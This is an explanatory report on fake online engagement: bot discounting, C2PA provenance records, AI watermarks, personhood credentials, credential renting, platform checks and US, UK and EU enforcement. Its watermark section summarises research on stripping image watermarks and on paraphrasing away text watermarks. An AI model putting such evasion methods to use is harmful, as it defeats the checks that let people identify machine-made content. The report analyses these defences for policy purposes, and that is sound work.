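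Discounting suspected fake engagement makes it less valuable without requiring certainty about any single account. It also makes it harder for operators to learn which accounts were detected, because a discounted account appears to work normally, unlike a banned one. For the same reason, people whose likes a platform wrongly discounts may never find out, so they can't appeal. Platforms could reduce this harm by telling users when a discount has lasted more than a few weeks, and by checking whether particular languages or political groups receive more discounts than others.

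If a platform ignores 10,000 fake likes in its rankings but still displays them, the likes still provide social proof. Discounting fake likes also does little about accounts that send scam links or harass people, because those accounts can do harm without any likes. Platforms still need to remove these accounts, preferably based on evidence of what they did as well as a high bot score.

Operators could also turn either approach against their opponents. If a platform gives less weight to accounts that behave alike, an operator can have fake accounts copy the likes and reposts of a rival's real supporters, making those supporters look like part of a botnet. A reversible reduction in weight would harm them less than a ban.

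## Do provenance labels and proof of personhood help?

Platforms that struggle to detect fake accounts could ask for evidence in advance. Provenance, a record of where content came from and how it was made or edited, can help show whether an AI system produced an image or text. Proof of personhood shows that an account belongs to one real person.

Likes, follows and streams have no content to label, so provenance labels can't help with most fake engagement. In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) imagine many AI-run accounts that only repost what real people have written. The posts would all pass a provenance check even though their popularity was fake.

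### How signed records and watermarks work

The main standard for signed records is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group. It works in five steps:

1. A camera, image generator or editing program writes a short record of how it made a file.
2. It calculates a fingerprint of the file, a number that changes if anyone alters even one pixel.
3. It signs the record and the fingerprint with a secret cryptographic key.
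4. Anyone can use a matching public key to check the signature, and recalculate the fingerprint to see whether the file has changed.
5. If someone edits the file in a program that supports the standard, the program adds its own signed record.

A valid signature shows which company's software or device issued the record and that nobody has changed it since. The picture can still be misleading, because someone can photograph a screen with a camera that signs its images. A missing record means very little, because taking a screenshot removes the record. When Indicator tested AI labels, saving an AI-generated video on a laptop before uploading it was enough to lose the metadata.

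A watermark is harder to lose because it is part of the content. According to AI Productivity's *AI Content Labeling Systems Face Their Biggest Test Yet*, Google's SynthID hides a signal in an image's pixels or a recording's sound wave, and the signal should survive cropping and compression. Determined attackers can still remove many watermarks. In *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, Xuandong Zhao and colleagues (2024) added random noise to watermarked images and had an AI system reconstruct them. This removed four kinds of watermark and left the images looking much the same.

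Text watermarks matter more for fake reviews and comments. A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, usually with several reasonable options. In the scheme that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023) describe in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, a secret rule divides the options into "green" and "red" at each step, and the model favours green. If the two lists are equally long, about half the words in human writing will be green by chance. For a text of n words, the detector calculates

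**z = (green words − n/2) / √(n/4)**

which is the number of standard deviations by which the green words exceed what chance would produce.

Suppose a model picks green words three-quarters of the time. A 200-word review would have about 150 of them, giving a z of 7.1, and the chance of a human writer matching that by luck is less than one in a trillion. A 16-word comment would have about 12, giving a z of only 2. About 4% of human comments of that length would have at least 12, so a platform that used 12 as its threshold would wrongly flag about 380 of every 10,000. Pooling 20 comments from the same account could give much stronger evidence.

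Editing also weakens text watermarks. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), Kirchenbauer and colleagues had people thoroughly paraphrase watermarked text. The detector then needed about 800 words or word parts, on average, to identify the watermark with confidence. Operators can avoid watermarks entirely by running an open-weight model without one, so text watermarks will mostly flag text from careless operators and honest users.

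### Do platforms show the labels?

Indicator published 516 posts containing AI-generated images and videos on five platforms in October 2025, and the platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. In March 2026 Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. IPTC, the press standards body behind one of the labelling systems, explained many of the failures.

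| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Missed Meta's content |
| Pinterest | 67% | Missed Google's content |
| YouTube | About 50% | Labelled all of OpenAI's content but missed some of Meta's |
| TikTok | About 33% | Missed some of Meta's content |
| Instagram | 14% | Apparently didn't read C2PA records |

LinkedIn and Pinterest each missed AI-made content from one of three companies. Meta's image generator stores its record that an image is AI-made in a different part of the file from the one C2PA uses, and LinkedIn doesn't check there. Pinterest checks both places but can't read the more complex version of C2PA that Google uses. Platforms could fix these failures by agreeing to read the same records.

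Every platform except Instagram did better in March than in October. But these audits measured how well platforms label content from mainstream tools that are supposed to mark their output. People who want to deceive can use other tools or remove the provenance records before posting.

OpenAI acknowledges that most social media platforms strip metadata from uploaded images, and in May 2026 it said it would add SynthID watermarks to its own images. But a watermark helps only if someone can check for it. In August 2026, Indicator reported that it had found detectors for six of 13 companies and fooled all but one of the detectors.

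Some platforms are also trying to limit how much AI content people see. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Can the apps stop AI slop?* that Snapchat stopped recommending wholly AI-generated videos in its Spotlight feed and that Pinterest lets users reduce the amount of AI content they see. These measures can only affect content that the platform recognises as AI-made.

### What do labels do to readers' trust?

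In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) showed headlines to 4,976 people in the US and UK. Participants thought headlines labelled "AI-generated" were less accurate, even when the headlines were true or a person had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false.

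Labeling a message as AI-generated may do little to make it less persuasive. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues had 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies. The messages moved opinions by 9.7 percentage points on average. Telling participants that an AI system had written the messages did not significantly change this effect, although nearly everyone believed the label.

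Labels that appear on only some AI content could also make the rest look more trustworthy. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that fact-check warnings on some false headlines made readers more likely to believe false headlines without one. An Instagram user who relied on AI labels would have been wrong about 86% of the AI images in Indicator's March audit.

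Even perfect labels wouldn't show whether a review was honest. Signed records could be more useful as evidence of a purchase. If a restaurant signed its digital receipts, a review site could reject fake ones.

### How a personhood credential works

A personhood credential lets someone prove to a website that they are a real person without revealing who they are. Adler and colleagues leave the exact design open, but one common approach works like this:

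1. The user's phone creates a long random number and keeps it secret.
2. The user shows an issuer, such as a government office, that they are a real person who hasn't already received a credential from it.
3. The issuer certifies the secret number without seeing it.
4. When the user joins a website, the phone combines the secret with the site's name to calculate a pseudonym.
5. The phone sends the pseudonym with a "zero-knowledge proof", a mathematical demonstration that it comes from a certified secret, which reveals nothing else.

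The pseudonym is

**pseudonym = H(secret, site name)**

where H is a function that is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. If the same person tries to open a second account on the site, the phone produces the same pseudonym and the site can refuse. On another site the result is a different, apparently unrelated number. The two sites can't tell that it's the same person, even if they and the issuer share all their records. A site can also block a pseudonym, so that someone it bans can't simply open a new account.

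Adler and colleagues favour having several issuers, each of which gives a person at most one credential. This gives people a choice and stops any one institution from controlling access to the internet. But if a site accepts five issuers, someone could have five accounts there. The extra accounts would hardly matter for likes on a popular video, but they could decide a close vote in a small community.

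Several of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded the company behind World ID, the best-known biometric credential. The paper states that it doesn't endorse any particular system.

### Who can check that a person is unique?

| Method | Main advantage | Main weakness | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government ID | Governments already try to give each person one identity | About 850 million people have no official ID | Widespread, but sites usually learn the person's name |
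| Iris scan (World ID) | Can compare a newcomer with everyone already enrolled | Needs a special device, and people can't change their irises | 17.9 million sign-ups by April 2026 |
| Phone number | Most people already have one | An extra one costs about 10 cents | Most large platforms |
| Vouching by other users | Needs no official documents | One person can gradually collect several identities | About 17,000 people on Proof of Humanity in 2022 |

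Many sites check government ID from a photo of the document and a selfie, but AI can now fake both. Checking the digital signature on a passport's chip is much safer, and a phone could turn the result into a credential that hides the holder's name. The Canadian province of British Columbia already issues a similar credential, and a 2024 EU regulation requires member states to offer digital identity wallets by the end of 2026.

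World ID scans a person's irises with a device called an Orb. Its 17.9 million sign-ups, a company figure in Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026), equal about 0.2% of the world's population, and only about 1.1 million were in North America. In October 2026 World made its app available in more than 150 countries, but users must still visit an Orb to prove they are unique, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*. The app's quick phone check shows only that someone is present. The company has also laid off staff and decided to focus on five countries, according to Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity*. For many people who download the app, the nearest Orb may therefore be in another country.

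Privacy regulators have objected to World's methods. Bavaria's Data Protection Authority for the Private Sector (2025) reprimanded the Worldcoin Foundation for storing iris codes as plain text for almost ten months and ordered it to erase iris codes. The Philippine privacy commission ordered Tools for Humanity to stop processing personal data. GMA News' *NPC orders Tools for Humanity to stop operations over data privacy concerns* reports that the commission considered payment for scans an "undue influence" and the scans themselves "excessive and not necessary". Spain's regulator warned the company in February 2026 that its planned relaunch there could break the law, but PPC Land notes that the warning was not a finding of a violation.

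World can fix a storage problem by changing its software. The objection to payment is harder to answer, because World originally attracted people by offering them cryptocurrency, and it's unclear how many would have let it scan their eyes without being paid.

Vouching avoids both documents and scans, but *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) points out that if people can get verified whenever they like, one person can do it again later under another name. Requiring everyone to appear at the same time would prevent this, because nobody can be in two places at once.

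### Can people rent out their credentials?

A few operators can control many accounts even when a system verifies that each account belongs to a different person. This happened on Idena, a blockchain network that launched in 2019 and aimed to give each person one vote and an equal reward. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) describes the network's first three years.

Every one to three weeks, all of Idena's members had to solve six picture puzzles within the same two minutes. Bots couldn't solve the puzzles at the time, and a person could keep up with two or three accounts at most. Idena also discouraged people from selling accounts by locking up 20% of each account's earnings. A seller could withdraw this money right after a sale, and the withdrawal cancelled the account's verified status, so buyers had little reason to trust sellers.

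Operators got around this by renting accounts. Members kept solving the puzzles themselves but gave an operator their secret keys, sometimes for payment. By May 2022, 23 operators controlled at least 40% of the accounts, and three of them controlled about 19%. The rewards were only $2 to $14 per member for about half an hour's work every few weeks. Ohlhaver and colleagues had little reason to exaggerate the failure, since two of them, Nikulin and Berman, owned Idena's currency, and Nikulin had helped to found Idena.

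Idena paid people for being verified, which gave operators an unusually strong reason to collect accounts. Sellers of fake engagement would have a different reason, but they could use the same method. Limits per person would still raise their costs. Suppose a site allows one account per credential, renting a credential costs $5, and the alternative is a phone verification at 10 cents. Here is what accounts would cost for some of the attacks described earlier:

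| Goal | Accounts | With phone numbers | With rented credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get 31 AI respondents into a close poll | 207 | $21 | $1,035 |
| Make up a quarter of the active members of a forum | 333 | $33 | $1,665 |
| Supply 50,000 followers | 50,000 | $5,000 | $250,000 |

Bulk sellers would suffer most. At 2 cents per follow, a seller would have to sell follows from each account to 250 customers to recover the $5. The seller would also have to find 50,000 people willing to rent out their credentials, any of whom could report the scheme. But a developer who wants to sway a town's debate about a bypass might be willing to pay $1,665.

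Credentials would also make bans more effective. If the forum removed all 333 accounts every week, replacing them for ten weeks would cost about $333 with phone numbers and $16,650 with credentials, because each replacement credential requires a new person.

However, the system's privacy protections make renting cheaper. A rented credential can open an account on every site that accepts it. If an operator uses each one on ten sites, the cost falls to 50 cents per account, only five times the price of a phone verification. A site that bans the account can't warn the other nine, because the credential has a different pseudonym on each site. If everyone had the same pseudonym everywhere, sites could share bans, but they could also track honest people across the internet.

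Issuers can make credentials harder to rent out by requiring people to renew them in person. The $5 price is only an assumption, and the actual price would depend on how often people had to renew and how poor they were. Sites also have to enforce a limit on how many accounts one credential can verify. Without a limit, Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear, where people pass the check and hand the accounts over to AI.

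### What do the checks cost honest people?

Suppose a site has 100,000 accounts, 5% of them fake, and starts requiring a credential. If 5% of the genuine members can't or won't get one, the site loses 4,750 people and removes at most 5,000 fakes.

Those 4,750 people would not be a random sample, because refugees often lack documents and some older people would struggle with the technology. A government that issues credentials could also refuse them to its critics. If sites made verification optional, unverified people could still post, but others might dismiss them as bots. Schroeder and colleagues warn that when AI accounts flood a platform, both readers and ranking systems may fall back on badges and follower counts, which favour people who are already prominent.

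Anonymous speech also depends on what people believe about their privacy. A nurse who wants to report dangerous conditions at her hospital may not understand zero-knowledge proofs, and may stay silent rather than trust one. Her caution would be reasonable, since a site can still track her through her browser or internet address. Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood*, want to let people add facts such as their age or employer to a proof, which would increase the risk. If the nurse proved that she was 43 and worked at the hospital, her manager might guess who she was.

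Ordinary identity checks pose more obvious risks to privacy and free speech. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained images of about 70,000 users' government IDs through a company that handled customer support. In 2007 South Korea began requiring large websites to verify commenters' identities, but its Constitutional Court struck down the rule in 2012 because it restricted free speech. A personhood credential would expose much less than either system, but only if sites don't also ask for an ID.

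### How could someone authorise an AI agent openly?

A rule of one account per person doesn't have to ban AI agents. Someone could let an agent act for them as follows:

1. The owner's phone signs a permit that names the agent, the tasks it may do and an expiry date.
2. The agent shows a site the permit, along with proof that a verified person signed it.
3. The site labels the agent as automated and counts its actions towards the owner's limit.
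4. If the agent breaks the rules, the site can stop the owner from authorising others.

The site doesn't need to know the owner's name. For example, it could let each person's agents buy four concert tickets in total, whether the person runs one agent or a thousand. World makes a similar argument for its own product, since the number of agents can keep growing while the number of people is limited. It introduced a tool called AgentKit for this purpose in March 2026, and *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) reports that World's October tools for banks also include agent verification.

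A permit shows that somebody is responsible for an agent, but not that anyone is interested in the posts it likes. Suppose 1,000 verified people tell their agents to "like good posts", and all the agents run on the same model. Those 1,000 likes might carry little more information than a few independent opinions. A site could sensibly let agents shop, book and ask questions while leaving their likes out of its rankings.

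Sites would still have to look for people who ignore the permits and secretly let an agent run their account, for example by checking whether the account is active at all hours.

### What have platforms tried?

In November 2025 X began showing the country or region where each account appeared to be based. Users soon found popular accounts that posed as American supporters of Donald Trump but seemed to operate from places such as Nigeria and eastern Europe. The labels can be wrong if someone is travelling or uses a VPN, which hides a user's location. They also don't show whether software runs an account or how many other accounts its operator has.

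Country labels are useful against careless impostors, but others could probably get around them cheaply. To appear American, an operator would need an American internet address and perhaps an American phone number. At the average prices in the Cambridge index, an American phone verification costs 18 cents more than a Russian one.

Reddit labels permitted automated accounts and asks users to verify that they are human only when their account behaves suspiciously, such as by posting too fast. Reddit may restrict accounts that fail this check, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* says Reddit prefers outside verification services, so that it doesn't learn users' real identities and the services don't learn their Reddit usernames.

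Checking only suspicious accounts greatly reduces the burden on honest people. If a site asked only the owners of the 950 accounts flagged in the earlier example to verify themselves, it would leave the other 9,050 alone, and the 475 genuine users flagged by mistake could show that they were real.

Reddit started with Face ID and passkeys (login keys that people unlock on their own devices). These checks show that someone is probably there, but not that the person has only one account. If a phone farm paid a worker $3 an hour and each check took ten seconds, a check would cost less than a cent in labor. Reddit has also considered World ID and government ID services, which would be harder to cheat but more intrusive.

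It isn't clear how much X's labels or Reddit's checks have reduced fake engagement. The dating app Tinder uses a stricter measure, Face Check, which has users record a short video of their face and looks for the same face on other accounts. In October 2025 Tinder's owner, Match Group, reported that where Tinder had introduced the check, users' exposure to "bad actors" had fallen by 60% and reports of bad actors had fallen by 40%.

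These are the company's own figures, and they don't show how much of the improvement came from limiting people to one account. Some scammers may also have moved to other apps. Faces are unusually easy to check on dating apps because most users want to show theirs. Members of an anonymous forum for recovering addicts would give up much more by submitting to a face check.

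## What does the law forbid, and is it enforced?

Identity checks are mostly voluntary, but some laws set penalties for fake engagement. These laws can apply to the business that buys it, the seller, the platform that displays it, or the company whose AI tool wrote it. American law focuses on buyers and sellers, while Britain and the European Union also impose duties on platforms.

| Who | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
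|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Can't knowingly buy fake reviews, followers or likes | Can't commission fake reviews | Can't commission fake reviews or endorsements |
| Seller | Can't sell them | Can't write fake reviews or offer services that supply them | Can't submit fake reviews or endorsements |
| Platform | Not liable for merely hosting fake reviews | Must take reasonable steps against fake reviews | The largest must assess and reduce manipulation |
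| AI tool maker | No specific federal duty | No specific duty | Must mark AI-generated content |

### The American review rule

The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024), in effect since 21 October 2024, bars businesses from writing, creating or selling reviews that misrepresent whether the reviewer exists, whether they used the product, or what their experience with it was. The FTC gives AI-generated reviews as an example of reviews by people who don't exist. A customer who has a chatbot polish a true account doesn't break the rule, and ordinary consumers aren't liable under it for the reviews they write.

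This ban applies to a business that buys fake reviews of its products only if the business "knew or should have known" that they were fake. The same test applies to anyone who buys or sells fake followers, views or likes. According to FTC staff, businesses have no general duty to investigate, but they can't ignore obvious warning signs, such as purchased reviews that describe the wrong product. The test also protects a company whose rival secretly buys it fake followers to get it into trouble. The rule separately bans paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative. That ban has no knowledge test, and it applies even to sincere reviews by real customers.

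The ban on fake followers covers only those that misrepresent someone's influence for a commercial purpose. A singer who buys 10,000 followers to win a record deal is covered, but a candidate who buys them to look popular with voters probably isn't.

The maximum civil penalty is $53,088 per violation. Agencies normally raise such limits for inflation each January, but *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, a memo from the White House budget office, kept the 2025 amounts because a government shutdown had prevented officials from producing the October 2025 price data needed for the calculation.

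Faking reviews was illegal before the new rule, but the FTC had trouble making offenders pay. *Bad Influence* (Wilner, Hannah and Esquenet, 2020) describes the agency's settlements with the follower seller Devumi and the skincare company Sunday Riley, which paid nothing even though its staff had posted fake reviews of its products. In 2021 the Supreme Court took away the FTC's main way of getting money back for consumers. The new rule gives the agency a faster route to refunds and lets it seek penalties for a first offence.

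### Warning letters and the first cases

The FTC took its first public step under the rule 14 months later, on 22 December 2025, when it sent warning letters to ten companies. The lawyer Jehan Patterson reports that the FTC didn't name the companies and that it relied on consumer complaints and information from the companies themselves. The template for the FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025) gives recipients five business days to explain how they will comply. Its example of banned conduct is paying employees to get five-star reviews from friends and family, which doesn't require AI.

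In April 2026 the FTC announced a settlement with TruHeight, which sold supplements that supposedly made children taller. The agency alleged that employees had written several thousand five-star reviews on the company's website, and that bots had posted comments on its Facebook and Instagram pages. Truth in Advertising, a consumer group, reports that TruHeight allegedly bought more than 150 fake profiles for this.

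The final order imposed a $4 million judgment on TruHeight and its two owners. They couldn't afford the full amount, so the FTC suspended the rest once they had paid $750,000. That payment is about the maximum penalty for 14 violations, and it also settled the claims about children's height.

The second case began on 11 May 2026, when the federal government and Illinois sued Premium Home Service, a company near Chicago. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgments, and Other Relief* (2026) alleges that the company posed as thousands of local repair businesses and misled well over 100,000 customers. One electrician's supposed address was a doughnut shop, and a heating company's was a town fountain. Two of the five-star reviewers, "Rory Kendall" and "Betty Curtis", used photos of a professor and a former executive, and neither name was in the company's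 customer database. Investigators could therefore find evidence of fakery without determining whether AI wrote the reviews. Minnesota filed a parallel suit under its own consumer laws, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General sues Illinois-based home services broker for deceiving homeowners* (2026).

Reviews have also featured in broader FTC cases. Newsroom America (2026) reports that the fashion retailer SHEIN agreed in November to pay $100 million over several alleged practices, including suppressing negative reviews, breaking shipping promises and making misleading claims about supply chains. Because the payment covers all of these, it gives little indication of the penalty for faking reviews.

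The maximum penalty would deter most sellers if they expected to pay it. Suppose a kettle seller posts 20 invented reviews and gains $1,500 in profit. If each review is one violation, the maximum is

20 × $53,088 = $1,061,760

A seller who cared only about money would give up a $1,500 gain if the chance of having to pay $1,061,760 were above about one in 700. If the government could collect only $50,000 from the seller, the chance would have to be above 3%. Most small sellers probably face a much lower risk than that. Amazon blocked more than 275 million suspected fake reviews in 2024, but the FTC had brought two cases under the rule by mid-May 2026.

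The rule doesn't let customers or competitors sue, so they have to use other laws. Those lawsuits could raise the risk for violators. National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) reports class actions over similar conduct under state laws in Florida, California and Illinois.

### Rytr and the makers of AI tools

Rytr sold an AI writing assistant with 43 templates, including one for testimonials and reviews. For $29 a month, subscribers could generate unlimited text. The FTC's *Complaint*, published in September 2024, describes a user who typed only "this product" and "dog shampoo". The tool wrote a review as a delighted owner whose dog was shedding less and had a shinier coat. The FTC argued that such invented details would almost certainly be false for anyone who posted the review.

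According to the complaint, 24 subscribers each used the tool to generate more than 10,000 reviews. One generated over 39,200 reviews for "replica" designer handbags and watches in one month, and another generated over 83,000 for packing and moving services.

The FTC accused Rytr of giving its customers the means to deceive and of engaging in an unfair practice that was likely to harm consumers. Rytr settled, and in December 2024 the FTC banned it from offering any service for generating reviews. Consumer Reports (2024) had supported the case, arguing that fraud was by far the most likely use of the tool.

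Two of the five commissioners dissented. Andrew Ferguson pointed out that the complaint didn't identify a single Rytr review that anyone had published, and Melissa Holyoak called the alleged harms speculative. Ferguson later became chairman, and in December 2025 the agency withdrew the ban.

The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* gives three situations in which a supplier can be responsible for its customers' deception:

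- It gives them deceptive marketing material.
- Its product is inherently deceptive.
- It knows, or has reason to know, that they will use the product to break the law.

The FTC concluded that the complaint had shown none of these. Rytr hadn't published any reviews itself, and an honest customer could use the tool to write a first draft and then correct it. Ferguson had argued that the complaint's logic would also make pencil and printer manufacturers liable. In the order, the FTC also cited the AI Action Plan, in which the Trump administration told the agency to reconsider past orders that "unduly burden AI innovation".

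The FTC had examples of the generated text, but it reported no matches on review sites in its complaint, which was a real weakness in its case. Still, one account generated 39,200 reviews of replica handbags in a month, more than 1,200 a day, and it's hard to think of an honest reason to write that many. A company that notices such an account has good reason to suspect fraud. The withdrawal leaves room for a future case on those grounds, because one of the FTC's objections was that the complaint never alleged that Rytr knew its customers were breaking the law.

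The FTC might have met both sides' concerns with a narrower order, such as one that limited how many reviews each account could generate and required the tool to ask about the customer's actual experience. But even a complete ban would have done little to reduce the supply of fake reviews, because general-purpose chatbots can write them too.

### What must platforms do?

American platforms have little legal duty to look for fake reviews. The FTC's rule exempts businesses that merely host reviews, and another federal law, Section 230, generally protects websites from liability for what users post. A platform is still responsible for its own claims. The FTC took action against the review site Sitejabber for allegedly presenting ratings from people who hadn't yet received their orders as ratings from customers who had.

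Britain gives platforms more responsibility. Since 6 April 2025, under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act, businesses that publish reviews have had to take "reasonable and proportionate" steps to prevent and remove fake ones. The Act also bans writing or commissioning fake reviews and offering services that supply them. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court.

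The CMA's best-known agreements on fake reviews came from investigations opened in 2021 under older law. In January 2025, Google promised to put warnings on the profiles of British businesses that used fake reviews, and to remove all reviews of the worst offenders for at least six months. In June 2025, Amazon agreed to strengthen its detection of fake reviews and to punish sellers who attach a popular product's reviews to a different product. Neither company paid a fine, but the promises could matter more than a fine because customers would see a warning beside a café's star rating while choosing where to eat.

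The EU's Digital Services Act covers more kinds of fake engagement. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce serious risks from their services, including "inauthentic use or automated exploitation". The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover. This duty doesn't make a platform liable for every fake like, and the platform has considerable freedom to choose its measures.

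In December 2024 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether TikTok had done enough about coordinated manipulation during Romania's presidential election. A year later it fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, partly because anyone could buy a blue "verified" tick without a meaningful identity check. That finding is relevant to impersonation, but it rested on the Act's ban on deceptive design, and the other findings concerned X's advertising records and researchers' access to data. The fine therefore didn't settle how much fake engagement a platform may leave in place before it breaks the law.

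Kalameyets and colleagues argue that the Act could be used against shops that sell fake engagement but lacks guidance on how. They found the shops through major search engines. Google's search engine is large enough to have duties under the Act, but it's unclear whether those duties include removing such shops from its results.

### Must AI accounts identify themselves?

The EU's AI Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for its transparency duties. Companies that provide chatbots must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless it's obvious. Providers of generative AI must also mark its output so that software can recognise it. People must disclose any deepfakes they publish, and any AI-written text they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest. The duty for text doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility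 for it.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed giving AI systems already on the market until February 2027 to start marking their output. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed on an earlier deadline, 2 December 2026. The delay did not affect the other transparency rules.

These duties fit fake engagement poorly. A fake hotel review probably isn't text about a matter of public interest, and a like contains no text to mark. An AI account that argues about an election fits better, but its operator is unlikely to label the posts and can run an open-weight model that adds no mark.

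Since July 2019, California has banned using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into buying something or to influence their vote. An operator can comply by clearly disclosing that the account is a bot. The law applies only to accounts whose posts or actions are all or nearly all automated, so an operator could argue that it doesn't cover an account if a person approves each post. Few court cases have involved the law.

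States have had more success with general laws against fraud and impersonation. In 2021 three companies that supplied fake comments on net neutrality agreed to pay New York more than $4 million. The state didn't need to show that a bot had written anything, because the companies had used real people's names without their consent.

### Has enforcement made fake engagement scarcer?

The most useful evidence of a law's effect would be a rise in prices or a fall in supply after it began. Existing studies mostly cover a single point in time, and they show that sellers still operate openly. NATO's researchers bought from ten sellers a year after the American rule began, and Surfshark found followers for about 2 cents each in August 2026. Prices might have been lower without the laws, but buyers don't have much trouble finding a seller.

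Britain's plan to ban SIM farms offers a better test. In April 2025 the government announced plans to make it a crime to possess or supply one without a legitimate reason, with unlimited fines in England and Wales. Once the ban is enforced, the Cambridge index could show whether British phone verifications become more expensive than those in similar countries. A higher British price would mostly affect operators who need British numbers, such as those who contact voters on WhatsApp, because someone selling Facebook likes could switch to Russian numbers at 8 cents each.

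Many sellers are also outside the jurisdiction of the countries where their customers live. An American court can order a Russian seller to pay a penalty, but it would struggle to collect it. Payment companies are easier to regulate, and many sellers use mainstream ones. Sellers cut off from card payments could still take cryptocurrency, but buying followers would become less convenient for an ordinary café or influencer.

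It can also be hard to prove what someone knew. Michael Smith of North Carolina, who was convicted over fake music streams, had described his scheme in emails. But a café owner who hires a marketing agency may honestly believe the agency will attract real followers. That excuse is much less convincing if the agency delivers 50,000 followers overnight for $1,000.

Governments could make operators easier to find by requiring real names on every account, but that would also expose whistleblowers and dissidents. Such a rule would probably be unconstitutional in the United States, because the Supreme Court ruled in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995) that a state couldn't ban anonymous campaign leaflets. A law like California's is easier to defend, since a bot can disclose that it is automated without revealing who runs it. But if one person runs 300 labelled bots under different names,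 readers still won't know that all 300 opinions came from that person.
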